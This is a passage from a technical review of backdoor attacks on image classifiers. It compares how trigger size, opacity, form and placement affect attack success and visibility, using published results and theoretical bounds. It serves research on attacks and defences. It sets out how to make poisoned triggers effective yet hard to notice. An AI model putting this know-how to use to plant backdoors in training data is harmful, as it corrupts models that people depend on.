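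Gao and colleagues wanted a trigger that was both sparse and faint, so on CIFAR-10 they let it change at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels and no value by more than 8/255. These limits also cap the L2 norm, which cannot exceed the L∞ norm times the square root of the number of values changed. With three colour values per pixel, the cap is 0.0314 × √300 ≈ 0.54, about a fifth of the norm of the white patch on mid-grey.

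Gao and colleagues change only 100 pixels, so the choice of pixels matters. They repeatedly adjust the trigger to make a classifier without a backdoor favour the target class, capping each change at 8/255. Every few steps, they find the 100 pixels that most influence the target class and set the trigger to zero everywhere else. The result scores 0.993 on SSIM. BadNets, which uses an opaque checkerboard patch, scores 0.974, and WaNet, which uses a warp designed to escape notice, scores 0.973, so SSIM can't separate the two.

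### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran tested whether 40 people could spot triggers in photographs of traffic signs. For each attack, they mixed 25 original photographs with a triggered copy of each and asked every participant whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack. They explained beforehand how the attacks worked and what to look for. In *BppAttack*, Wang, Zhai and Ma repeated the test and added their own trigger, which rounds each colour value to one of 32 levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

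The table shows the share of triggered signs that participants took for genuine alongside the scores that Tajalli and colleagues measured for the same kinds of trigger. The comparison is rough because the scores come from CIFAR-10 photographs, not traffic signs.

| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Missed, Nguyen and Tran | Missed, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 25.8 | 0.0044 | 8.7% | 4.2% |
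| Blended | 21.0 | 0.0483 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.5 | 0.0043 | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| Colour rounding (BppAttack) | 40.5 | 0.0002 | – | 50.7% |

The LPIPS scores for the patch and the warp are practically equal, but people missed the warp four to ten times as often as the patch. PSNR does rank the triggers correctly here, although it worked poorly for the faded square. Participants missed only 2.7% of the sine-wave stripes in one study and 1.7% in the other, so an added trigger that covers the whole image can still be easy to see.

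Someone guessing at random would miss half of the triggered signs. With WaNet, people missed about 40%, and they caught some of the others because a round sign was not quite round or a straight edge curved slightly. They also mistook 17.4% of the clean images for altered ones. With colour rounding, people did no better than guessing on either triggered or clean images.

Two other studies asked people to pick the altered image out of a group of five, where guessing is right 20% of the time. In the study by Gao and colleagues, 20 participants judged five groups each and chose correctly 23% of the time. With only 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 32%, so the trigger was not obvious but may have been slightly noticeable.

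Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. Their attack targets training sets enlarged with AI-generated pictures, and it alters the image generator's internal representation of a picture before the generator turns it into pixels. They told 20 participants about typical triggers, then showed them 200 groups of pictures from each of three datasets. The participants were wrong 80.22% of the time on average, almost exactly the 80% expected from guessing. Xiang and colleagues note that generated pictures already contain odd details, which make a trigger harder to identify.

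### Visible but innocent-looking

Participants in all four studies were asked to look for something wrong, so the results show whether people can see a trigger, not whether they would find it suspicious. A yellow Post-it on a stop sign is easy to see, but most passers-by would take it for litter or a prank. *LaserGuider* (2024) lists earrings, sunglasses, bandanas and tattoos among the triggers used in earlier physical attacks. Abbasi and colleagues add clothing colours and background objects, and describe work that searches large image collections for everyday objects that could serve as triggers without image editing. Norms and perceptual scores are little help with such triggers, because a pair of sunglasses can change a photograph of a face a lot and still look ordinary.

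Whether a trigger is noticed also depends on which images somebody inspects. A reviewer checking a training set may notice the same sunglasses on hundreds of people, especially if the labels are also wrong. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) follows Chen and colleagues in blending its triggers, which include a hat and a bow tie, faintly into the training photographs, at opacities of 0.2 to 0.4.

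Other attacks also use a fainter trigger in training than at test time. Tajalli and colleagues measured the trigger of one patch attack, Adap-Patch, on CIFAR-10 and found an average L2 norm of 2.06 in the poisoned training images and 6.77 in the test images. A paper that reports only the smaller figure gives the size of the trigger that a reviewer of the training data would see, but omits the size of the larger trigger that the attacker uses at test time.

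## Does a larger trigger give a stronger attack?

An attacker can raise a trigger's strength in the poisoned training images, in the test images, or in both. Raising both usually increases the attack's success rate until it is close to 100%, and raising only the test strength usually increases it too. Raising only the training strength helps at first, but beyond a certain point fainter test triggers start to fail.

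A grid separates these cases, with a row for each training strength and a column for each test strength. Lin and colleagues measured the full grid for each of seven attacks, whereas most other experiments cover only the diagonal, where the two strengths match.

### Changing both strengths together

Wang and colleagues tested matched patches to check their statistical theory of backdoors. They set every pixel in a square in the lower right corner to the same brightness value, between 1 and 30 on the 0–255 scale. The square was 2×2 pixels on MNIST and 3×3 on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of the training set and trained a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier.

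| Patch brightness | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Attack success rises with brightness on both datasets, and clean accuracy generally rises too. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a larger trigger moving the poisoned images further from the clean ones, so that the false labels interfere less with what the model learns about clean images.

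The MNIST results are easier to interpret because the corner is black in every digit, so the patch's brightness equals the change it makes. On CIFAR-10, a patch of brightness 1 is nearly black and already changes a mid-grey corner a lot. A patch of brightness 30 changes it slightly less, so those columns don't show the effect of a larger change and are doubtful evidence for a theory about added triggers.

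In their 2023 experiments, Abad and colleagues varied the trigger's area instead of its brightness. Their square patches were 4%, 6% or 8% as wide and as high as the image, so even the largest covered only 0.64% of it. They trained 11,120 backdoored models, most of them with these patches, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. All the models used transfer learning, which takes a network already trained to recognise other images and retrains only part of it, usually the last layers.

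Attack success often jumped as the patch grew. On MNIST with AlexNet, a white corner patch succeeded about 10% of the time at 4% or 6% of the image's width, and as much as 80% of the time at 8%. With 1% of the data poisoned, success on a ResNet rose from 40% to more than 90% when a black patch grew from 6% to 8%. Patches in the middle of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where they cover part of the object, had almost no effect on three of the four networks when they were smaller than 8%.

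Abad and colleagues conclude that patch size matters more than the poisoned fraction. They varied the two by comparable amounts, because doubling a patch's width quadruples its area, and their poisoned fractions also span a factor of four. But transfer learning may exaggerate the importance of size. Frozen layers can't learn to detect a small patch, so the backdoor depends on what those layers already respond to.

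A larger patch also helped little when it was in the wrong place or the wrong colour. On TinyImageNet, most corner patches failed at every size, and the best result was about 40%, for a green patch at 8%. Black patches in the corners of MNIST images also had little success, because those corners are already black. On one CIFAR-10 network, the smallest patch had about 10% success when it was black and almost 90% when it was white, although the two patches were also in different corners.

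### How Lin and colleagues filled in the grid

Training and test triggers can differ even if the attacker wants them to match. A website may compress an uploaded photograph, and a sticker looks smaller from further away. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier researchers mostly assumed that a mismatch would harm the attack, and the few who studied mismatches changed the pattern in arbitrary ways. Lin and colleagues instead changed one measurable setting at a time, which they call the trigger's intensity. They used seven attacks in 13 configurations, because some attacks come with several patterns.

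| Attack | Trigger | Measure of intensity | Weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | white square | opacity | 0.2 to 1 |
| BadNets | picture of a bomb, a flower or a Pokémon | width in pixels | 2 to 10 (8 to 24 on faces) |
| Blended | Hello Kitty or noise over the whole image | opacity | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| SIG | Barni and colleagues' sine wave | amplitude | 4 to 20 (8 to 40 on faces) |
| BppAttack | coarser colours | colour depth | 8 to 0 |
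| Compress | traces of JPEG compression | JPEG quality | 90 to 10 |
| WaNet | warp | warping strength | 0.4 to 2 |
| Styled | Gotham, Kelvin or Lomo photo filter | weight on the filtered image | 0.1 to 1 |

For each configuration, they made a poisoned training set at every intensity, trained a model on each set, and tested every model at every intensity. They did this on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that they divided into eight classes by features such as smiling. They poisoned 5% of each training set, or 10% for CelebA. They used a small network for MNIST and the 18-layer network ResNet-18 for the rest.

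Their most detailed grid covers 21 training opacities and 21 test opacities for a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner of MNIST digits. Because the corner is black, blending the square in is the same as adding it, so the grid is evidence about both kinds of trigger. The table below shows some of the results, with training opacity down the side and test opacity across the top.

| Training opacity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
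|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.2% | 14.8% | 24.7% | 35.5% |
| 0.2 | 63.6% | 93.5% | 96.1% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| 0.3 | 29.1% | 94.8% | 98.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 43.5% | 91.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 9.9% | 12.0% | 53.1% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 9.8% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 76.8% | 99.9% |

A model trained and tested with the trigger at opacity 0.5 gives 98.9% success. Training at full opacity and testing at 0.5 lowers this to 76.8%, even though the training trigger is twice as strong. Testing the full-opacity model at 0.2 gives 10.0%, which means the trigger has no effect, because the rate evidently includes digits that already belong to the target class. Reversing these two opacities, by training at 0.2 and testing at full opacity, gives 97.8%.

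### Changing only the test strength

The same asymmetry appears on CIFAR-10 for triggers that overwrite, blend, add and warp. The table compares each trigger at full strength (the top of its range) and at half that setting.

| Trigger | Half and full strength | Half in both | Half in training, full in test | Full in training, half in test | Full in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | opacity 0.5 and 1 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 46.5% | 100.0% |
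| Bomb picture | 5 and 10 pixels wide | 79.3% | 84.6% | 16.4% | 97.8% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | opacity 0.15 and 0.3 | 96.9% | 100.0% | 14.4% | 99.9% |
| Sine wave | amplitude 10 and 20 | 66.3% | 96.5% | 19.8% | 96.5% |
| Warp | strength 1 and 2 | 95.5% | 100.0% | 65.3% | 99.8% |

The sine wave is the only trigger here that adds to the image. Halving its training amplitude does not weaken the attack as long as the test amplitude stays at 20. The bomb picture is the clearest exception, since a model trained on the 5-pixel version falls 13 points short of the matched 10-pixel attack.

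Lin and colleagues call the response to stronger triggers generalisation and the failure on weaker ones overfitting. To explain both, they compared the activity of the neurons most involved in the backdoor on clean and triggered images. The activity differed more when the test trigger was stronger. Training with a stronger trigger made the activity produced by a given test trigger harder to distinguish from the activity on clean images.

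The MNIST grid fits this account. For every training opacity from 0.2 upwards, the success rate passes 50% at a test opacity between about a third and just under half of the training opacity. This is roughly what we would expect if training put the dividing line partway between the clean images and the triggered ones. A stronger training trigger would then move the line further from the clean images, so images with faint test triggers would stay on the clean side.

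In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler magnitude test on warps, blended patterns and a sharpening filter. They divided each attack's usual setting by increasing whole numbers until the attack success rate fell below 90%. The rate declined as the trigger shrank, and dropped sharply once the trigger was very small.

Their description suggests that they kept one model and weakened only the test trigger, so the experiment would be a single row of the grid. But their formula has a separate model for each strength, and they plot clean accuracy at each step, although clean accuracy can't change unless the model does. If they retrained the model each time, they measured the diagonal. Lin and colleagues' grids suggest that the difference matters, because success usually falls much faster along a row than along the diagonal.

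Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a physical test. They trained models on digital triggers, then photographed objects with real stickers of various sizes or through translucent pink plastic sheets of various opacities. The attacks worked when the physical trigger was stronger than the training trigger and failed when it was weaker, though they generally succeeded less often than with digital images.

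A stronger trigger at test time doesn't always work better. In further tests of the white square on eight networks, with 10% of the data poisoned, an EfficientNet trained at opacity 0.2 gave 100% success at a test opacity of 0.4 but only 62% at full opacity. After training at full opacity, seven of the networks gave about 10% success at a test opacity of 0.2, but SimpleViT still gave 70%. With warps, success can fall and then rise again as the test strength increases. On CelebA, a model trained at warping strength 0.4 gave 99% success at 0.6, 44% at 1.0 and 85% at 1.6.

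Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, change the test trigger's pattern instead of its strength, so their results have little bearing on size.

### Changing only the training strength

Each column of the grid keeps the test trigger fixed while the training trigger gets stronger. For MNIST digits tested at opacity 0.25, attack success is 12.6% after training at 0.1, 95.1% at 0.2 and 97.1% at 0.3. It then falls to 78.6% at 0.5, 23.0% at 0.7 and 10.4% at full opacity. Lin and colleagues found this rise and fall across their attacks, with a peak near where the training and test strengths match. Flynn and colleagues prove that a best training strength also exists in a simplified mathematical model of an added trigger.

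The rise occurs because a model can't learn a trigger that is too faint. On MNIST, training with a trigger at opacity 0.05 had no effect at any test opacity. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, a model trained on a white square at opacity 0.2 was fooled 13.3% of the time when tested at the same opacity, and only 25.9% of the time at full opacity. When the training and test opacities were both 0.3, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time.

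The minimum depends on the poisoned fraction as well as the trigger, and probably also on the network and the training method. When Lin and colleagues doubled the poisoned fraction to 10%, the matched attack at opacity 0.2 rose from 13.3% to 70.7%. In the MNIST grid, with 5% of the data poisoned, the matched attack at opacity 0.1 (a brightness of about 26) gave 10.1%. Wang and colleagues poisoned the same fraction and got 97% from a smaller patch of brightness 10, but they used a ResNet instead of a small network.

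Results can also differ between experiments in the same paper. A second MNIST grid for the white square has the same overall pattern as the first, but when the trigger is at full opacity in training and half opacity in testing, the success rate is 22.0%, compared with 76.8% in the first grid. The rise and fall in success rate is therefore better established than the exact opacity at which an attack starts or stops working.

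Fainter training triggers also tend to lower clean accuracy, but the size of the drop differs greatly between two studies. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower with weaker training triggers, but the loss stayed below 2%. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST results, clean accuracy was 17 points lower with the faintest patch than with the brightest.

### Mixing strong and weak training triggers

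A model trained on a strong trigger learns it easily but doesn't respond to faint triggers at test time, while a very faint trigger may not be learned at all. Lin and colleagues tried training with two strengths at once. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with the white square, at opacity 0.1 in half of the poisoned images and at a higher opacity in the other half. They then tested each model at ten opacities from 0.1 to 1.0 and recorded the worst and average success rates.

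| Training opacities | Worst success | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from any single opacity | 10.61% | 84.67% |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 89.29% | 98.76% |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 92.77% | 99.08% |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | 66.98% | 92.83% |

The best mixture of opacities raised worst-case success from 10.61% to 92.77%. This mixture is listed as 0.1 and 1.0 in the paper's abstract, but as 0.1 and 0.7 in the detailed results. The 10.61% baseline is slightly too low because it covers only single opacities of 0.4 and above. Training at 0.2 alone had a worst case of 16.2%, still far below the mixtures in the table.

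This is surprising because the faint examples are nearly useless on their own. When a model was trained only at opacity 0.1, the attack succeeded just 16.4% of the time, even with a fully opaque test trigger. A model trained on a mix of examples at 0.1 and 0.7 responded to a test trigger at 0.1 more than 90% of the time. A plausible reason is that the model learns to use the pattern from the strong examples, then learns from the faint ones to respond to weaker versions.

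Mixing trigger opacities in training works only if the model can learn the higher-opacity half. A mix of 0.1 and 0.2 gave only 40.1% attack success at full test opacity, compared with 97.2% for a model trained at 0.2 alone.

### Opacity, amplitude and area are different kinds of size

Raising a trigger's opacity or amplitude makes the same change to the image stronger, but enlarging a patch changes pixels that the smaller patch did not cover. If the patch is a picture, enlarging it also moves its details. The L2 norm does not capture this difference. For example, on a uniform background, doubling a white square's opacity and doubling its width both double the norm.

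On CelebA, an attack can fail when the trigger is larger at test time than in training. A success rate of about 28% on this dataset means that the trigger has no effect. For a model trained with a bomb picture 8 pixels wide, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time when the bomb was 18 pixels wide at test time, but 72.7% at 20 pixels and 34.1% at 24. For a flower, success fell from 99.5% at 10 pixels to 37.2% at 12. Lin and colleagues think that the larger pictures fail because they overlap too little with the smaller ones. Success also fell for a white ring, whose outline shifts as it grows, from 95.1% at 10 pixels to 33.4% at 12.

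Training on a mix of trigger sizes can also weaken the attack. With the Pokémon picture on CIFAR-10, a model trained on patches 2 and 3 pixels wide had only 16.2% success on a 10-pixel test patch, although models trained on either width alone reached 86.6% and 91.7%. Another mixture helped. Training on widths of 3 and 10 pixels gave 80.9% success on a 2-pixel patch, compared with 10.6% for training on 10 pixels alone.

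These settings have no common unit, so the experiments can't rank different kinds of trigger by strength. Lin and colleagues leave a universal measure of intensity to future work. The evidence that larger patches and brighter patches work better also doesn't show whether size or brightness strengthens the attack more for the same increase in norm.

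## At equal size, is a local patch or a spread-out change stronger?

Many papers compare patches with triggers that cover the whole image, but nobody appears to have compared two triggers of the same size that differ only in form. Most papers fix only the poisoned fraction and use each attack's usual settings, so the triggers also differ in size. Which form is stronger at equal size may depend on whether size is measured by L2 norm or by visibility.

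### Head-to-head results

Gao and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of 20 people from VGGFace2, a face dataset, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The patch was a 3×3 checkerboard on CIFAR-10 and a white 20×20 square on the larger face images. The blended pattern had an opacity of 0.2, and the added trigger, from an attack called TUAP, changed no pixel value by more than 8/255.

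| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, VGG | Faces, ResNet | Faces, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Blended | 98.2% | 98.3% | 99.95% | 100% |
| Added (TUAP) | 85.5% | 69.1% | 85.8% | 83.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 47.9% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

The patch narrowly beats the blended pattern on CIFAR-10 but narrowly loses to it on faces. It beats the warp everywhere, but Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. They tested a patch and the WaNet warp on five networks and three datasets, poisoning less than 10% of the data. The warp won in all 15 combinations, with a success rate above 98% in each. The poisoned fraction probably explains part of the reversal. WaNet also usually assumes that the attacker controls training, which Gao and colleagues' attacker does not.

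*An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) comes close to an equal-L2 test, apparently by accident. On CIFAR-10, it reports a mean squared change of 189 for a BadNets patch and 200 for a sine wave on the 0–255 scale, which correspond to L2 norms of 2.99 and 3.07 on the 0–1 scale. The patch succeeded 100% of the time and the sine wave 99.7%, both too close to the maximum to show which is stronger. On ImageNet, the patch had only about 40% of the sine wave's L2 norm and still succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the sine wave.

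*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) also tested two triggers of roughly equal size, poisoning 10% of the data with either a white 3×3 square or a Hello Kitty image blended in at an opacity of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, the square succeeded 94.4% of the time and Hello Kitty 96.7%. On traffic signs with a ResNet, the square succeeded 95.0% of the time and Hello Kitty 99.7%. Judging by Tajalli and colleagues' PSNR scores, the two triggers have similar L2 norms on CIFAR-10, with the blended one about a tenth smaller. The spread-out trigger was therefore slightly stronger here. The white square may be at a disadvantage because it hardly changes a corner that is already bright, whereas a checkerboard contrasts with any background.

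Sine waves are harder to compare because attackers usually leave the labels correct, which is called a clean-label attack. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the sine wave succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the patch and 99.9% for the blended pattern. But clean accuracy was only 84.5% with the sine wave, compared with 91.3% for the patch and 93.5% for the blended pattern. Each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so if the attack was clean-label, every training image in the target class had stripes. If the model then failed to recognise almost all clean images of that class, we would expect accuracy to fall by about nine points, which is the gap between the sine wave and the blended pattern.

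The same problem affects comparisons at low poisoned fractions. *BaDExpert* (2023) used 0.3% for patches and blended patterns, but 2% for the sine wave "to achieve a considerable ASR" (attack success rate). A spread-out trigger does not necessarily require that much poison. Chen and colleagues' blended random pattern succeeded more than 97% of the time with only 115 poisoned images, about 0.02% of their training set.

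### Concentration, placement and pattern

In *TROJANZOO*, a platform for testing attacks and defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues varied the width and opacity of patches separately. On CIFAR-10, widening a faint patch (opacity 0.2) from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised success by less than 10% for most attacks. With a 3×3 patch, most attacks weakened sharply once opacity fell below 0.4. Their formula treats α as opacity, but their results make sense only if it is transparency, so their α of 0.8 is reported here as an opacity of 0.2.

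In their experiments on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, an opaque 3×3 BadNets patch succeeded 90.0% of the time, while a 7×7 patch at opacity 0.2 succeeded 11.4% of the time, which is close to chance. If the patterns contrast equally with the image, the total absolute change (the L1 norm) is almost the same, since 9 × 1 = 9 and 49 × 0.2 = 9.8. The opaque patch covers less area, but its L2 norm is about twice as large, in the ratio 3 to 1.4. The experiment therefore shows that concentration helps at equal L1, but it doesn't test whether it helps at equal L2.

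A trigger's pattern can matter more than any of these measures. An attack that optimised the trigger and the model together reached a 96.6% success rate with a faint 7×7 patch. When *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) swapped the patch images of two attacks, one attack's success rate fell from 59% to 51% and the other's fell from 86% to 2%.

Gao and colleagues also compared their sparse, faint trigger with two others under the same limits of 100 pixels and 8/255 per value. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, their trigger, which optimises both the choice of pixels and their values, succeeded 97.6% of the time. Optimising only the values gave 88.5%, and random noise gave 2.9%. Their trigger also beat TUAP, which has the same cap on each value but changes nearly every pixel, so its L2 norm can be about three times as large. This is good evidence that a sparse change can beat a spread-out one,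 but the chosen pixels lie along the body of the target object, such as an aeroplane's fuselage and wings, rather than in a square patch.

### Wang and colleagues' comparison of four attacks

Wang and colleagues prove that an added trigger of fixed length works best along a low-variance direction. To test this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they compared BadNets, WaNet, Adap-Patch and a related attack, Adap-Blend. They divided the trigger's change to each coordinate of the data by that coordinate's standard deviation. By this measure, the other three attacks changed low-variance coordinates more than BadNets did, and Wang and colleagues say this confirms that those three are more effective.

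The comparison gives neither success rates nor norms for the four triggers, so it can't confirm that. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, BadNets was far more successful than WaNet. The comparison also doesn't separate patches from spread-out triggers, because Adap-Patch uses patches too.

Measuring one coordinate at a time can also miss low-variance directions. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, the variance was 0.1 along the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens. A change of length 1 in that direction moves each pixel by only 0.71 of its standard deviation, but it moves the image by 3.2 standard deviations along that direction. A checkerboard patch makes many such opposite changes, so it can move an image far along a low-variance direction even if every pixel it covers varies a lot.

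### How a network picks up each form

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the results. Suppose a 3×3 patch changes the image by an L2 norm of 2.60. A filter with norm 1 that matches the change will add 2.60 to its output there. If the same norm is spread evenly over a 32×32 image, which holds about 114 blocks of that size, the change in each block has a norm of only 2.60/√114 ≈ 0.24.

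Later layers can add up the small responses, giving a total signal of 114 × 0.24 ≈ 27.7. Random variation that is independent between blocks grows only by a factor of √114 ≈ 10.7, so the signal-to-noise ratio is again about 2.6. For an ideal linear detector, form would make no difference if all pixels varied independently and equally. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so a slow gradient is harder to distinguish from natural variation than fine speckle is. Fine detail can therefore strengthen both a patch and a pattern that covers the whole image.

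Training often crops images at random, which affects small patches more than spread-out patterns. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border and cuts out a random 32×32 square. For a 3×3 patch in a corner of the original image, only 25 of the 81 possible crops (31%) contain the whole patch, and 32 (40%) contain none of it. Even the worst crop keeps 77% of a pattern that covers the whole image, though it also shifts the pattern.

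This fits a result in *BackdoorBench*. Networks usually learn triggered images faster than clean ones, but they learned BadNets images more slowly, though the attack eventually worked well. *BackdoorBench* suggests that the patch is too small to withstand the random changes made to training images. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with a patch in one top corner also responded to a patch in the other top corner, but not to one at the bottom. Random mirroring during training would explain this.

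Shrinking an image also weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. Halving its width and height by averaging turns a checkerboard of single black and white pixels into plain grey, but a larger solid square or broad stripes keep most of their contrast. The scale of the trigger's detail matters more here than whether the trigger is local.

### Differences between architectures

Pang and colleagues found that ResNets were the most vulnerable to backdoors overall, followed by DenseNets and then VGGs. *BackdoorBench* shows that the order depends on the trigger. BadNets was especially effective on a VGG, blended patterns worked about equally well on all three convolutional networks tested, and WaNet, SSBA and BppAttack were generally weakest on the VGG. *BackdoorBench* suggests that the shortcut connections in ResNets, which VGGs lack, may amplify the response to a trigger. Gao and colleagues'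 CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern, since switching from a ResNet to a VGG left the patch's success rate at 100% but weakened TUAP and WaNet. But in their face results, ISSBA succeeded 87.5% of the time on a VGG and 1.0% on a ResNet.

Vision transformers cut an image into square tiles and use attention to relate each tile to all the others. Doan and colleagues found these models at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks. On TinyImageNet, the patch succeeded 98.0% of the time on a vision transformer, compared with 96.2% on a ResNet-18 and 88.6% on a VGG-11.

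They then removed or shuffled tiles in the test images. Removing even a little of the image greatly reduced the patch's success on the transformer, but had less effect on convolutional networks. Shuffling the tiles barely affected the success of a faint reflection blended over the whole image, even though it made the transformer much worse at recognising clean images. A patch depends on a few tiles, whereas a reflection leaves some of the trigger in every tile. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) also found that tools for showing which parts of an image influenced a prediction highlighted the trigger on transformers but not on convolutional networks.

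*PASTA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that patches work better than blended triggers on vision transformers, and says that later attacks used patches designed to attract as much attention as possible. Its own experiments cover only patches, so they don't test whether patches are still better at equal norm.

### Physical triggers

A physical trigger such as a sticker overwrites pixels, but the resulting values depend on the camera and the light. Suppose a white sticker has a pixel value of 1.0 on paint with a value of 0.2. If the light halves and the camera does not compensate, the values become 0.5 and 0.1, so the contrast falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the trigger's L2 norm halves. Doubling the camera's distance also halves the norm, because the sticker keeps its contrast but covers a quarter as many pixels.

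For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven wearable triggers. With 25% of the training data poisoned, sunglasses, a bandana, dot stickers and two face tattoos each succeeded at least 94% of the time on all three networks tested. White tape succeeded 95% and 98% of the time on two networks and 81% on the third. Earrings were the least successful, at 58% to 85%.

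Size does not explain why the earrings failed, because the tattoos were about as small. When Wenger and colleagues used image editing to move the triggers, earrings succeeded 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it on a VGG network. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving a bandana off it lowered the rate from 98% to 72%. Only the last two layers of the networks, which were already trained to recognise faces, were retrained, and this may have made position more important.

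In a harder test, the attacker could poison images of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. The two larger objects, sunglasses and bandanas, were also least affected by blur, compression and noise. Models trained on digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas responded about as well to real ones. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a similar result with traffic cones.

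Distance and angle matter more for object detectors, which have to find objects in a scene as well as classify them. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) used a T-shirt printed with a face and found that the attack generally succeeded more often at short distances and narrow angles. *Detector Collapse* (2024) also found that fixed patterns became much less reliable as distance and angle changed. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relationship between objects as the trigger. Its success rate was close to 100% in four videos and only about 5% lower in two with longer distances and more extreme angles. That trigger has no fixed pattern, so the result does not help compare patches with spread-out changes.

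None of these studies compares a worn object with an equally large spread-out change in front of the same camera. A reflection in a window could serve as the spread-out change, because it adds light to the scene behind the glass. But *Natural Backdoor Datasets* notes that the reflection attack it reviewed created its reflections by image editing, which did not show whether real reflections would work.

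## How large must an added trigger be for an attack to succeed?

Several theorems give the size an added trigger needs, which depends mainly on how much clean data vary in the trigger's direction and how many training examples carry the trigger. An attacker who poisons a fixed fraction of the data can succeed with a modest trigger, or a tiny one if clean data don't vary in its direction. With a single poisoned example, the size that guarantees success can be thousands of times the length of a clean image.

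### Success relative to a clean model

Wang and colleagues study a classifier with two labels, 0 and 1, where 0 is the attacker's target. The attacker selects each training example with probability φ, adds a fixed vector η to the selected inputs and sets their labels to 0, whatever they were before. The attacker can't interfere with training. This is a dirty-label attack because it changes labels, and the trigger is matched because the attacker uses the same η at test time.

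The model estimates the probability that an input's label is 1. The ideal output is the true probability, f*(x), on a clean input and 0 on a triggered input. The risk is the average loss from the gap between the model's output and the ideal. The clean risk and the triggered risk correspond to clean accuracy and attack success rate, except that the triggered risk also counts inputs that already belonged to class 0.

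Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the number of training examples n grows, both risks of the poisoned model shrink at least as fast as the clean risk of an unpoisoned model. This comparison ignores constant factors. For example, if the unpoisoned model's risk is 1/√n and the poisoned model's risks are 50/√n, the attack counts as successful, although at n = 2,500 the unpoisoned model's risk is 0.02 and the poisoned model's risks are 1. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) object that an attack can meet this definition without any meaningful limit on its triggered risk.

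### How overlap causes errors

Clean and triggered examples that land in the same place look identical to the learner, so even an ideal learner has to compromise between them. Its output at x is

f*(x) × (the share of training examples at x that are clean).

Suppose 10% of the training examples are triggered (φ = 0.1), and a triggered example is nine times as likely as a clean one to fall in a particular spot. Clean examples there all have the label 1, and triggered ones have the label 0. Clean examples make up 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 9) = 50% of the data in that spot, so the ideal learner outputs 0.5, which is wrong for both groups. If the two groups never overlap, the clean share is 0 or 1 at every spot, and the learner can be right about both.

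The upper bounds turn this into a formula. Write s for the L2 norm of η, and h(r) for the probability that a clean input lies at least r from its class average along the trigger's direction, taking the larger value of the two classes. Write R for the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it trained on. For squared-error loss, the bounds are

clean risk ≤ [R + K·h(s/4)] / (1 − φ),

triggered risk ≤ [R + K·h(s/4)] / φ,

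where K is a constant that depends on the loss. More training data usually reduces R, but it doesn't change h, which comes from the overlap. Dividing by φ makes the second bound weak when there is little poison. At φ = 1%, it is 100 times the bracket, because a model can do badly on 1% of its data and still have a low overall risk. In a test on MNIST with a faint corner patch, raising φ from 0.1% to 1% raised accuracy on triggered digits from 41% to 92%.

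If the trigger pushes inputs from class 0 towards class 1, the upper bounds also require s to be at least 4cos(θ) times the distance between the class averages, where θ is the angle between the trigger and the line from class 0 to class 1. With a smaller s, the trigger could move examples labelled 0 into the middle of class 1.

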